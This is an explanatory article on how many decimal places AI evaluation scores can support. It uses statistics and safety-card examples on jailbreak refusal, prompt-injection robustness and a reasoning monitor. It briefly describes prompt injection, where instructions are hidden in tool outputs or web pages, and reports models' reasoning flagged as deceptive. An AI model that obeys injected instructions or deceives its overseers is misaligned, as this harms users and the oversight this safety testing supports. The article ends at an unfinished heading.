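# Decimal places in AI evaluation scores: what 0.850 says that 0.85 does not, and whether it can mislead safety decisions

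## What the digits of a measurement are meant to say

AI developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark score is the share of questions a model gets right, or an average of partial marks. It usually appears as a decimal such as 0.85 or a percentage such as 85%, though some publishers would print the same result as 0.850 or 85.0%. In the natural sciences, that last zero indicates a more precise measurement, because by convention scientists write only as many digits as the measurement supports. Does it indicate the same in an AI score, and can it mislead people who have to decide whether a model is safe?

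A trailing digit in an AI score misleads when readers or decision rules treat it as a confidence interval, the range statisticians put around a measurement to allow for chance.

Safety testing often needs a decision rule that gives a yes or a no. A developer worried about a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, may set a rule-out threshold, a score below which it concludes that the model lacks the capability. If the threshold is 0.85, a model that scores 0.849 falls below it, but the same model does not if its score is first rounded to two decimals.

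### From test questions to a printed score

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the steps of a typical test. The evaluator chooses the questions, fixes the wording of the prompts and the model's settings, runs the model, and then has its answers graded. For a multiple-choice question, a short program can compare the model's choice with an answer key. For an open-ended question, the grader is often a second language model with a written marking scheme, and the guide recommends checking its marks against human marks on a sample. If the model gets several attempts at each question, the evaluator also decides how to combine them, for instance by taking the mean or by giving credit if any attempt succeeds. The score is the average over the questions.

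The way a test is scored can matter far more than any decimal place. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports an extreme case. The model Gemma-4 attempted 1,000 questions from the CTI-RCM test, but the scoring program could read only two of its answers, both of which were right. The test's published scoring method divides right answers by readable answers, which gives 100.0%, a score with four significant figures that is based on two answers. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

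### Significant figures and trailing zeros

Significant figures are the digits of a reported number that the measurement supports, and the last of them is the first uncertain digit. OpenStax's *Significant Figures*, part of a physics textbook, explains this with a ruler. Someone who measures a stick with an ordinary ruler may report 36.7 cm, estimating the last digit by eye, but not 36.71 cm, because the ruler cannot resolve a hundredth of a centimetre.

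The zeros in 0.053 only hold the decimal point in place, so they do not count as significant figures. A trailing zero, one at the end of a decimal, does not change the value, so a scientist who writes it presumably measured that digit, and it counts. *A Practical Guide for Using Significant Figures* (Hornbuckle, 2026) gives 0.20 mm as a number with two significant figures. By the same rule, 0.85 has two and 0.850 has three. Whole numbers that end in zeros are ambiguous, since 1300 could have two, three or four significant figures. A score of "80%" has the same ambiguity, which "0.80" avoids.

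False precision means reporting more digits than the evidence supports. Vanhove (2015), in *Overaccuracy and false precision*, describes researchers who time people's responses in whole milliseconds, get 378, 512 and 483, and report an average of 457.7, which has a digit finer than the clock can measure. Vanhove calls this "false precision" and uses "overaccuracy" for reporting more digits than the amount of data supports. In common usage, "false precision" includes both, and in AI scores the shortage of data is usually the bigger worry.

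### The interval behind 0.85

The convention turns every printed number into a range. *Decimal places, significant figures, and rounding*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, interprets 2.7 as a value somewhere between 2.65 and 2.75. This is the implied interval, the set of values that would round to the printed number. Some chemistry teaching is more cautious and treats the last digit as uncertain by a whole unit, so that a balance reading of 6.72 g means a mass between 6.71 and 6.73 g. Applied to a benchmark score, the two habits give these ranges:

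| Printed score | Uncertain by half a unit (implied interval) | Uncertain by one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.845 to 0.855 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| 0.850 | 0.8495 to 0.8505 | 0.849 to 0.851 |

Under either habit, adding the zero makes the range ten times narrower, even though no one has asked the model any more questions. So neither range can be a confidence interval.

A confidence interval is calculated from the standard error, which is the typical distance, due to chance, between a measured average and the value it estimates. The standard error depends on how many questions the evaluator asked and how much the marks vary, so printing more decimal places doesn't change it. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions.

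Vanhove gives an example from linguistics. A researcher reported that a boy in New Zealand dropped his r's 68.3% of the time when he talked to local friends. The implied interval of "68.3%" runs from 68.25% to 68.35%. If the figure came from 1,000 recorded instances, 683 of them without the r, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 71%, which is almost sixty times as wide as the implied interval and almost thirty times as wide as the one-unit range. Similarly, if a model gets 850 of 1,000 questions right, the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from roughly 0.83 to 0.87.

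A score of 850 out of 1,000 is an exact count, so 0.85, 0.850 and 0.85000 are all true as records of one run on one set of questions. The uncertainty enters when someone uses the score to draw a conclusion about anything else. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its statistics on the assumption that the questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population. Safety decisions are about that population. A developer who tests a model on 1,000 hacking exercises wants to know what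 it could do against networks that are not in the test.

### Four meanings of "precise"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "precise", which can mean that an instrument measures in small steps, that its readings are repeatable, that the sampling error is small, or that the result is close to the truth. A bathroom scale illustrates all four meanings.

The scale in OpenStax's textbook reads in steps of 0.1 kg, so it can show 70.3 or 70.4 but nothing in between. A benchmark that marks answers right or wrong also has a step size. On a test of 20 questions, each right answer adds 0.05, so the possible scores include 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and the third decimal is always zero. On a test of 1,000 questions, the step is 0.001, so the third decimal adds information. A
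printed 0.850 means exactly 850 right answers, while 0.85 could mean any count from 846 to 854 (and perhaps 845 or 855, since programs round ties differently).

A person who steps off the scale and on again may see the reading change from 70.3 to 70.8. The scale displays tenths, but its readings can vary by much more than a tenth. AI test scores also have run-to-run variation, which is the change in score when the same model takes the same test again. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing test results, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two different models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that some variation remains even with the randomness turned off, for instance because of how a provider's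 computers process requests in batches.

Suppose the person now wants to know their average weight over a year, but weighs themselves on only five mornings in December. Even with a flawless scale, the average will be off if those mornings don't resemble the rest of the year, and they may not. This is sampling error. In a benchmark, it is the part of the uncertainty that comes from testing only some of the possible questions.

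Last, the scale may be wrong. If it shows two kilograms too much every morning, more weighings or a finer display will not help. A systematic error is one that pushes a score in one direction and does not shrink as questions are added. A common source in AI testing is contamination, where the test questions or answers are in the model's training data, or the model can reach them during the test, and it scores higher than it would on fresh questions. Gemma-4's 100.0% is a systematic error of another kind, which the same program would produce every time it ran over the same answers.

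When a language model grades the answers, it adds its own error to the score. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) considers claims of progress such as a score of 7.4 instead of 7.2 on MT-Bench, which a language model grades. A judge may favour a particular system's style, and the paper's equations show that adding judges reduces this part of the error but adding questions does not.

Physicists use "accuracy" for closeness to the truth and "precision" for agreement between repeated measurements. AI researchers use "accuracy" for the share of right answers, so a reported accuracy of 0.850 can be very inaccurate in the physicist's sense. The significant-figures convention deals at best with the step size of a measurement, not with these other meanings. OpenStax ties the convention to the precision of the measuring tool, but a tool with fine steps can still give readings that are wrong or that disagree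 with each other.

### A rough shorthand, even in physics

Professionals who handle measurements do not rely heavily on the convention. *Standard Practice for Using Significant Digits in Test Data* (2013), from the American standards body ASTM, accepts that trailing zeros show the rounding step, so a strength of 0.140 MPa has been rounded to the nearest 0.001 MPa and one of 0.14 MPa to the nearest 0.01 MPa. But it warns against inferring that a value is precise to its last digit. Engineers also disagree about what trailing zeros mean in a limit. In some fields "2.5 in. max" and "2.500 in. max" are the same limit, while in others the number of decimal places determines how far the inspector rounds a measurement before comparing it with the limit.

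In *Uncertainty as Applied to Measurements and Calculations* (2003), the physicist John Denker goes further and wants to abolish the convention, because it uses one numeral to express both a value and its uncertainty. Take a measurement of 1.234 with an uncertainty of 0.055. Rounded to 1.23, it has an implied uncertainty of 0.005, eleven times too small. Rounded to 1.2, it has an implied uncertainty of 0.05, which is about right, but the value has moved by 0.034, more than half the uncertainty. No number of digits gets both right, because each digit changes the implied uncertainty tenfold. Denker would instead write 1.234 ± 0.055, or 1.234(55) for short. He argues that the digits of a bare number limit the rounding error but do not indicate the overall uncertainty.

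Denker therefore thinks too many digits are much better than too few, since rounding destroys information. Vanhove would cut a third digit that the data cannot support, because it suggests a certainty that nobody has. Denker is concerned with people who will calculate with the number, and Vanhove with people who will only read it. As a compromise, Denker and Smith (2018), in *Guard Digits versus Roundoff Error versus Overall Uncertainty*, propose underlining the last significant digit and keeping some extra ones to its right. Stating the uncertainty next to the value resolves most of the disagreement. Careful laboratories determine the uncertainty first and only then round, as NIST (2019) directs in its guidance.

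### Why software prints a fixed number of decimals

In AI evaluation, a programmer usually chooses the number of decimal places before anyone runs the test, so that columns line up and scores are easy to compare. A computer that stores scores as ordinary decimal numbers doesn't distinguish 0.85 from 0.850. The final zero appears only when a formatting instruction turns the stored value into text. Without that instruction, 17 right answers out of 20 would often print as 0.85, and 17 out of 21 as 0.8095238 followed by more digits.

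One widely used open-source evaluation program writes every score in its results table to four decimals. It prints 0.8500 both for 17 right answers out of 20 and for 8,500 out of 10,000. A second column gives the standard error, which would be about 0.08 for the small test and less than 0.004 for the large one. If someone copies the score without the standard error, all four decimals remain, but readers can no longer see how precise the score is. According to *evalci*, the evaluation literature has largely reported scores without an error bar.

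## Calculation: how many questions each decimal place needs

When a test marks every answer right or wrong, the score and the number of questions are enough to calculate the standard error.

Suppose a model has probability p of getting a randomly chosen question right. Its mark on that question is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average mark is p. The variance of a mark is its average squared distance from p. A right answer is 1 − p away and a wrong answer is p away, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). When the answers are independent of each other, their variances add, and the number of right answers out of n has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

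standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Evaluators don't know p, so they use the observed score instead. For a score of 0.85, the standard error is 0.357/√n. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

| Questions | Standard error | Usual 95% interval for 0.85 | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.080 | 0.69 to 1.01 | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 0.801 to 0.899 | 0.794 to 0.893 |
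| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.828 to 0.872 | 0.827 to 0.871 |
| 10,000 | 0.0036 | 0.843 to 0.857 | 0.843 to 0.857 |

Even with 10,000 questions, the interval is wider than the range from 0.845 to 0.855 that a bare "0.85" implies.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports a real score of about this size. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, refused 85.8% of a set of jailbreaks about high-risk biology. (Jailbreaks are prompts written to get a model past its training to refuse.) OpenAI prints the 95% interval, 81.8% to 88.9%, next to the score. That interval is 7.1 percentage points wide, while the last digit of the score stands for a tenth of a point.

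### Small tests

With 20 questions, the usual interval extends above 1, the maximum possible score. The Wilson interval in the last column avoids this. It contains every value of p for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the observed score. For 17 right answers out of 20, it runs from about 0.64 to 0.95.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how badly the usual interval does on small tests. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent values roughly follow a bell curve, which is the source of the figure 1.96. They simulated 80,000 tests in which imaginary models of known ability answered 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true ability 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer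 and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which treats all abilities as equally likely before the test and then updates on the answers. For 17 out of 20, the Bayesian interval is also about 0.64 to 0.95.

A shortfall of 2.5 percentage points hardly affects which decimals a 100-question test can support. The choice of formula matters more when a test has a few dozen questions, or when the score is close to 0 or 1. Small tests are not rare. Bowyer and colleagues mention 15 problems in the AIME mathematics competition, 75 machine-learning competitions in MLE Bench and an average of 55 examples per task in LiveBench. They expect small tests to become more common because testing advanced or specialised skills requires expensive expert labels.

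### A hundred times more questions for each decimal

Solving the formula for n gives the number of questions needed for a chosen precision. For a 95% interval that extends h on each side of the score, n = p(1 − p) × (1.96/h)². Matching the implied interval of 0.85 requires h = 0.005, so n is about 19,600. Matching that of 0.850 requires h = 0.0005, so n is about 1.96 million. Because n is proportional to 1/h², each additional decimal place requires a hundred times as many questions.

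Few tests could grow that much. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million. At the same price per contract, labelling 19,600 contracts would cost about $77 million, and labelling 1.96 million would cost about $7.7 billion.

The number of questions needed also depends on the score. For a half-width of 0.005, a score of 0.50 needs about 38,400 questions, but a score of 0.99 needs only about 1,500. If a results table gives every score to the same number of decimals, the last decimal is therefore more reliable for some scores than for others, even if all of them come from one test.

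### A statistical test for a single digit

Requiring a 95% interval to fit inside the implied interval is a strict test. *Credible Numbers* (Astier and Wolak, 2024) proposes a more lenient one. Astier and Wolak are economists, and in their field, as in AI evaluation, software prints a fixed number of decimals, usually two or three, however precise the estimate is. For example, an estimate of −1.136 with a standard error of 0.342 gets as many decimals as one of −0.951 with a standard error of 0.021.

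Their test takes the digits one at a time, from left to right. For each digit, it asks whether the data rule out a true value that lies a whole unit of that digit away from the estimate. For the 5 in 0.85, a whole unit is 0.01, so the data have to rule out true values of 0.84 or less and of 0.86 or more. This takes two one-sided tests, one in each direction, and the digit is significant if both succeed at a chosen error rate α. For a large sample, the procedure comes down to one comparison:

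standard error × z ≤ one unit of the digit

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. It is 1.645 for α = 0.05 and 1.28 for α = 0.1. The test does not depend on the digit's value, so the same test applies to the last zero of 0.850 and the 7 in 0.847.

For a score of about 0.85, the two standards need these numbers of questions:

| Decimal place | 95% interval within half a unit | Astier and Wolak, α = 0.05 | Astier and Wolak, α = 0.1 |
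|---|---|---|---|
| First | 196 | 35 | 21 |
| Second | 19,600 | 3,450 | 2,100 |
| Third | 1.96 million | 345,000 | 209,000 |

Astier and Wolak get lower numbers mainly because they allow an error of a whole unit instead of half a unit, which cuts the number of questions needed by a factor of four. Their smaller multiplier accounts for the rest of the difference. Under both standards, the third decimal of 0.850 needs far more questions than benchmarks usually have.

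Astier and Wolak applied their test to more than 90,000 estimates that the *American Economic Review* printed between 2000 and 2022. Of these estimates, 58% had three decimals and another 23% had two. Even at the lenient α of 0.1, more than 60% of the printed digits were not significant. The problem affected main effects as well as minor control variables. In a second dataset, which contained only the main effects of studies in 15 economics journals, most estimates in nearly every journal had no significant digit other than zero. Only about 1% of the estimates in the *Review* had too few digits by the same test.

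Printing only significant digits can turn an estimate that is clearly different from zero into "0". Astier and Wolak therefore suggest printing one digit beyond the last significant one, which would still remove about a third of the digits in the *Review*. For a benchmark score of about 0.85, this looser rule (at α = 0.05) allows two decimals on tests with 35 to 3,450 questions, three on tests with up to 345,000, and four, as in 0.8500, only on larger tests.

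### Questions that come in groups

These calculations treat the questions as independent draws from a wider population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* makes the assumption explicit by splitting the mark on each question into two parts. The first is the average mark that the model would get if it answered that question many times, and the second is the luck of one particular answer. The variance of the score is then

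(variance between questions + average variance within a question) / n

Asking every question several times and averaging the marks reduces only the second part. If, for example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, a second attempt at every question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining third comes from which questions are in the test, and only more questions can reduce it.

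For tests with partial marks, Miller replaces p(1 − p) with the variance of the marks. This variance is smaller, so using p(1 − p) makes the interval too wide. Miller says Meta made this mistake in its report on its Llama 3 models.

Treating related questions as unrelated causes a more serious error in the opposite direction, because it can make the standard error too small. Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Such a group contains less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, a method borrowed from the social sciences. It adds a term to the ordinary variance for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when the model does better than average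 on both questions or worse than average on both.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, they were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, they were 0.51 and 0.46, so clustering hardly mattered. The number of questions needed is proportional to the square of the standard error. Since DROP's clustered standard error is about three times the ordinary one, its 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

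Qiu (2026) checked the effect in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* by drawing many test sets of the same size from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many versions. When a small mathematics model answered 100 problems from 100 different templates, its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws. With ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, but in the second it contained the right value only 51% of the time.

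A formula from survey statistics explains most of the increase. With m questions in each group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, which gives a factor of about 7.7 for groups of ten. A hundred problems therefore give about as much information as 13 independent ones, and a significant second decimal needs about 26,000 questions instead of 3,450. Results on tasks from the same software project are much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 projects, 40 tasks from two projects give about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

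Clustered standard errors are reliable only with a fair number of groups. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole groups, a method closely related to Miller's, the 95% intervals contained the right value 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% with two software projects. With one project they never did, because a single group gives no information about how groups differ.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

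The difference between two models' scores can be estimated more precisely than either score. Suppose two models take the same 1,000-question test and get 850 and 830 right. The standard errors of their scores are 0.011 and 0.012. If the models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.016, and the 95% interval would run from −0.012 to 0.052, which includes zero.

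But suppose that both models are right on 810 questions, only the first is right on another 40, and only the second is right on another 20. They disagree on only 60 questions, and the other 940 contribute nothing to the difference. The standard error of the difference, calculated question by question, is 0.0077, smaller than that of either score. The interval now runs from 0.005 to 0.035, so the first model is very probably better at questions of this kind.

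*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends this paired comparison wherever two models have answered the same questions, and gives a formula that uses the correlation r between their marks:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If two scores have equal standard errors, the difference between them is more precise than either score whenever their correlation, r, is above 0.5. The correlation is usually positive because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

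Comparing two models on the same questions can justify a third decimal that neither score could justify alone. Suppose two models score 0.854 and 0.846 on the same 1,000 questions and disagree on only 12, where the first model is right on ten and the second on two. The difference is 0.008, with a standard error of about 0.0035. Chance alone would rarely produce such a split, but rounding both scores to 0.85 hides it. A third decimal preserves the difference, although readers still need the question-by-question results to tell whether it is more than noise.

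Even with pairing, detecting a small difference takes many questions. In Miller's example, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 between two models needs 969 questions. (The example uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference on each question, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730.) Detecting a difference of 0.001 takes 900 times as many questions, which is well over half a million with either variance.

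### The objection that a fixed test has no sampling error

HumanEval, a benchmark of Python programming, has 164 problems, and evaluators normally run all of them. One could argue that sampling error therefore doesn't apply, because nobody drew the problems from a larger collection and every model faces the same ones. On this view, a score of 139 out of 164 states exactly how a model did, and all the digits of 0.848 are justified, as any further digits would be.

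Survey mathematics leads to the same conclusion if the target is the score on a fixed pool of questions. Qiu's variance formula uses this target and multiplies each sampling term by one minus the share of the pool that the evaluator used. If the evaluator uses the whole pool, those terms are zero, and the only remaining variance comes from randomness in the individual answers, which would vary from one run to the next.

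The objector is asking about what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, which the count gives exactly, while Miller is asking about what NIST calls generalized accuracy. The 164 problems are a small sample for estimating generalized accuracy, and a score of 0.85 on them has a standard error of about 0.028.

Sometimes benchmark accuracy is the right target. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier models, to check that the old attacks had not started working again. The known attacks are the whole population for that purpose. Other safety decisions usually depend on generalized accuracy, so sampling error still matters.

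A stronger version of the objection is that benchmark questions are not a random sample of any population. People wrote them or collected them from convenient places, and Miller calls the wider population hypothetical. This is a fair criticism of the confidence interval, but it isn't a reason to trust more digits. If the questions are unrepresentative, the score has an additional error that the standard error leaves out, so the calculated interval is best read as a minimum for the uncertainty about other questions.

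### What the extra digits do reveal

Extra digits can let a reader work out the count behind a score, as in the earlier example of a 1,000-question test. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each is worth about 0.006. A single run with 139 right answers scores 0.848, and one with 140 scores 0.854. Both scores round to 0.85, but no whole number of right answers gives 0.850.

A published score of 0.850 on HumanEval therefore can't be the result of one complete run, correctly rounded to three decimal places. The evaluator may have averaged three runs, since 418 right answers out of 492 give 0.850, or dropped four faulty problems, since 136 out of 160 also give 0.850. Or someone may have added a zero to 0.85 to fill a column.

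Psychologists know this kind of check as the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised to find errors in published papers. If 25 people answer a survey question with whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.04. It can be 3.44 or 3.48, but a paper that reports 3.47 contains a mistake. The test works only when the steps between possible averages are larger than one unit in the last printed decimal place, which means fewer than 100 answers for two decimals and fewer than 1,000 for three. It can also fail with partial marks or weighted averages.

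Many AI benchmarks are small enough that readers can check whether a reported score is possible. A single run of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified can give 85.0% or 85.2% but not 85.1%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* lists HumanEval scores of 83.6% and 86.7% for two models, and neither score is possible in a single run of 164 problems, though this is harmless because the models are fictional.

The digits can also be a clue to the size of a test. In the card for Astra, OpenAI gives jailbreak scores for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in five categories each. All ten scores end in .0, .3, .5 or .8. A set of 400 attacks per category would produce this pattern, because each attack would be worth a quarter of a percentage point, and 85.75 rounds to 85.8. If the last digits were random, the chance of all ten having one of those endings would be about 1 in 10,000. The widths of the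 printed intervals suggest a similar number of attacks.

So there are two limits to the number of useful decimals. On a test with 10,000 questions, four decimals are enough to recover the exact count, but only the first two are significant by Astier and Wolak's test. Each hundredfold increase in the number of questions adds two decimals to the first limit and one to the second. Readers can use the extra decimals to check a publisher's arithmetic, but should ignore them when judging the model.

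### Perfect scores

The usual formula fails when a model gets everything right. With p = 1, the standard error is zero, so 20 right answers out of 20 would give a score of 1.000 with no uncertainty. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples from the test's own results, has the same flaw because every sample contains only right answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of whether a monitor can spot misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. Some results came from only two to five cases of misbehaviour, and OpenAI warns that when the monitor caught none of them, the error bars can be "misleadingly small or undefined".

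A better method is to find the highest failure rate at which a clean record would not be surprising. If a model fails with probability f on each trial, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 20 clean trials the failure rate could still be about 14% (the approximation gives 15%), after 1,000 it could be 0.3%, and after 6,000 it could be 0.05%.

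A printed 1.000 implies a true score of at least 0.9995, or a failure rate of at most 0.05%. Supporting the third decimal therefore takes about 6,000 trials with no failures.

OpenAI has published several scores of this kind for prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions into a model's input to make it disobey its developer or user. In the Connectors test, the attacks are in the output of tools the model uses. The GPT-5.6 card reports 1.000 for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and 0.999 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The section on prompt injection doesn't give the number of trials.

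If the scores are plain shares and all the models faced the same attacks, the digits reveal the minimum number of attacks. Luna must have failed at least once to score 0.999, and one failure rounds to 0.999 only if there were at least 667 attacks. If there were exactly 667, the three perfect models could still have failure rates of up to 0.45%, nine times the 0.05% that "1.000" implies. Out of a million attacks, 4,500 would succeed instead of 500. The gap between Luna and the others might also be a single attack.

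By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped Connectors and a companion test because recent models scored too close to the maximum to tell apart. The card for Astra reports newer tests in which an AI attacker called GPT-Red writes the injections. Astra scored 99.99% on direct attacks, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and 99.79% on indirect attacks, where the instructions sit in outside material such as web pages. *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's July article about the attacker, reports a 0.05% failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on direct attacks. None of these figures comes with a number of trials.

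If 99.99% is simply the share of attacks that failed, the test must have included at least 6,667 attacks, because with fewer, a single success would lower the score to 99.98% or less. One success in 6,667 would put the upper bound on the attackers' success rate at about 0.07%, so the true score could be as low as 99.93%. OpenAI would need about 154,000 attacks to confirm the last 9 to within half a unit, or 0.005 percentage points.

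All these bounds assume independent trials, but attacks are often variants of the same idea. If 6,000 attacks were ten variants each of 600 ideas, and the variants of each idea always succeeded or failed together, then seeing no successful attacks would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.5%.

The bounds also apply only to attacks like those in the test. OpenAI's Astra card reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which tried a different collection of 1,810 indirect prompt injections on the same models. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 1.000 on Connectors.

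## Published documents: how developers and leaderboards write their scores

To judge whether the decimals in a published score are meaningful, a reader needs its standard error, or at least the number of questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) found that only 16.0% of 445 papers introducing language-model benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Twenty-nine experts read the papers, which came from a search of 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024.

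With the zero in "16.0%", readers can work out the exact count, because out of 445 papers only 71 gives 16.0%, while any count from 69 to 73 gives "16%". But the zero doesn't mean that the share is accurate to a tenth of a point. Reviewers assessed 46 of the papers twice, and their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different set of reviewers could easily have counted several papers more or fewer.

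Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, looked more closely at 24 benchmarks, including some of the most popular. They graded each one on 46 criteria, with 15 points for meeting a criterion fully, 10 for meeting it partly, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 for ignoring it. For reporting statistical significance, the average grade was 5.62. The developers of 14 of the 24 benchmarks had neither tested the same model more than once nor reported any significance or uncertainty. (The average of 24 such grades moves in steps of about 0.21, so 5.62 must be 5.625, and its second decimal adds nothing to the first.)

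Even when authors report an interval, it may not have a sound basis. The standard formulas assume that the questions are a random sample, but Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions.

Developers' announcements are also hard to check. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 AI developers and could directly verify only 21% of the claims from the information released with them.

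### OpenAI's safety tables

In the system card for its o1 model, OpenAI (2024) compared four models on several sets of requests. The scores below are exactly as printed. The first three rows show the share of responses that were not unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and the last row shows the share of harmless requests that the model agreed to answer.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
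| Standard refusals | 0.99 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Challenging refusals | 0.713 | 0.92 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| WildChat (toxic conversations) | 0.945 | 0.98 | 0.971 | 0.957 |
| XSTest (harmless requests) | 0.924 | 0.94 | 0.976 | 0.948 |

The o1 scores never have more than two decimals, while every other score in the last three rows has three. If OpenAI had rounded everything to three decimals and then dropped trailing zeros, all three o1 scores in those rows would have had to end in zero, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. More likely, someone prepared the o1 column separately and rounded it to two decimals.

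If so, the "1" in the first row means only that o1 scored at least 0.995. It may have done no better than o1-preview, whose score of 0.995 looks worse because it has more decimals. A reader who assumes the "1" is exact would conclude that o1 never gave an unsafe response.

OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts are in either set of refusal tests. For WildChat, it took 200 conversations from each category of harmful content but doesn't give the number of categories. The XSTest scores are all multiples of 0.004, as they would be with 250 prompts. Their standard errors would then be between 0.010 and 0.017. With 250 prompts, o1's 0.94 could mean 234, 235 or 236 answered requests, whereas 0.940 would have meant exactly 235. Leaving out the zero makes the count slightly less certain, but it makes no real difference to estimating how o1 would do on other harmless requests, because the standard error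 is much larger than the difference of one or two prompts.

The same card has one table with complete counts. A monitoring model read the written reasoning behind 102,443 responses and flagged 180 of them as deceptive. OpenAI prints this as 0.17%, but 180 out of 102,443 is 0.176%, which rounds to 0.18%. The three categories of flagged responses are printed as 0.04%, 0.09% and 0.04%, so perhaps someone added the rounded percentages. The mistake is harmless, since the 95% interval runs from about 0.15% to 0.20%.

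The monitor's errors are a bigger concern. In a small validation set, it was right 92% of the time. If it wrongly flagged one in every thousand honest responses, about 100 of the 180 flags would be false alarms.

By August 2025, the formatting was more regular. All 16 scores in a table of jailbreak results in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) have three decimals, but the table has no intervals, and the section doesn't give the number of prompts. On prompts about non-violent crime, the larger GPT-5 model scored 0.995 and a faster version 0.934. By Astier and Wolak's test, the third decimal is significant only with about 13,500 prompts for 0.995 and about 167,000 for 0.934. OpenAI didn't treat the third decimal as meaningful, since it described the faster model as "close to parity" with the older GPT-4o, which scored 0.937.

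Elsewhere in the card, the faster GPT-5 model did worse than GPT-4o in several categories of disallowed content. OpenAI attributes the declines in non-violent hate, threatening harassment, and sexual content involving minors to "natural noise in the evaluation" and calls two others statistically significant. This is more informative than the decimals alone, but the text doesn't give the size of the noise or the number of prompts.

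Without those numbers, readers can't tell how large a decline the test could have missed. "Not statistically significant" means that chance could explain the difference, not that the model is as safe as before. For example, with 400 prompts per category and both models scoring around 0.75, an analysis that didn't pair the two models' answers would miss a real decline of five percentage points more than half the time. An interval would show readers this uncertainty.

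OpenAI began to give such intervals for at least some results. In the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, the table of static jailbreaks gives percentages to one decimal place, with 95% intervals in brackets. OpenAI still doesn't state the number of attacks there, though readers can make a fair guess from the pattern of the digits. The card's text reports a rise from 96.23% to 99.79% in the success rate against indirect prompt injections, with two decimal places but no interval.

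Comparing a score across successive cards is also risky. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because the evaluation was misconfigured.

### Anthropic's cards

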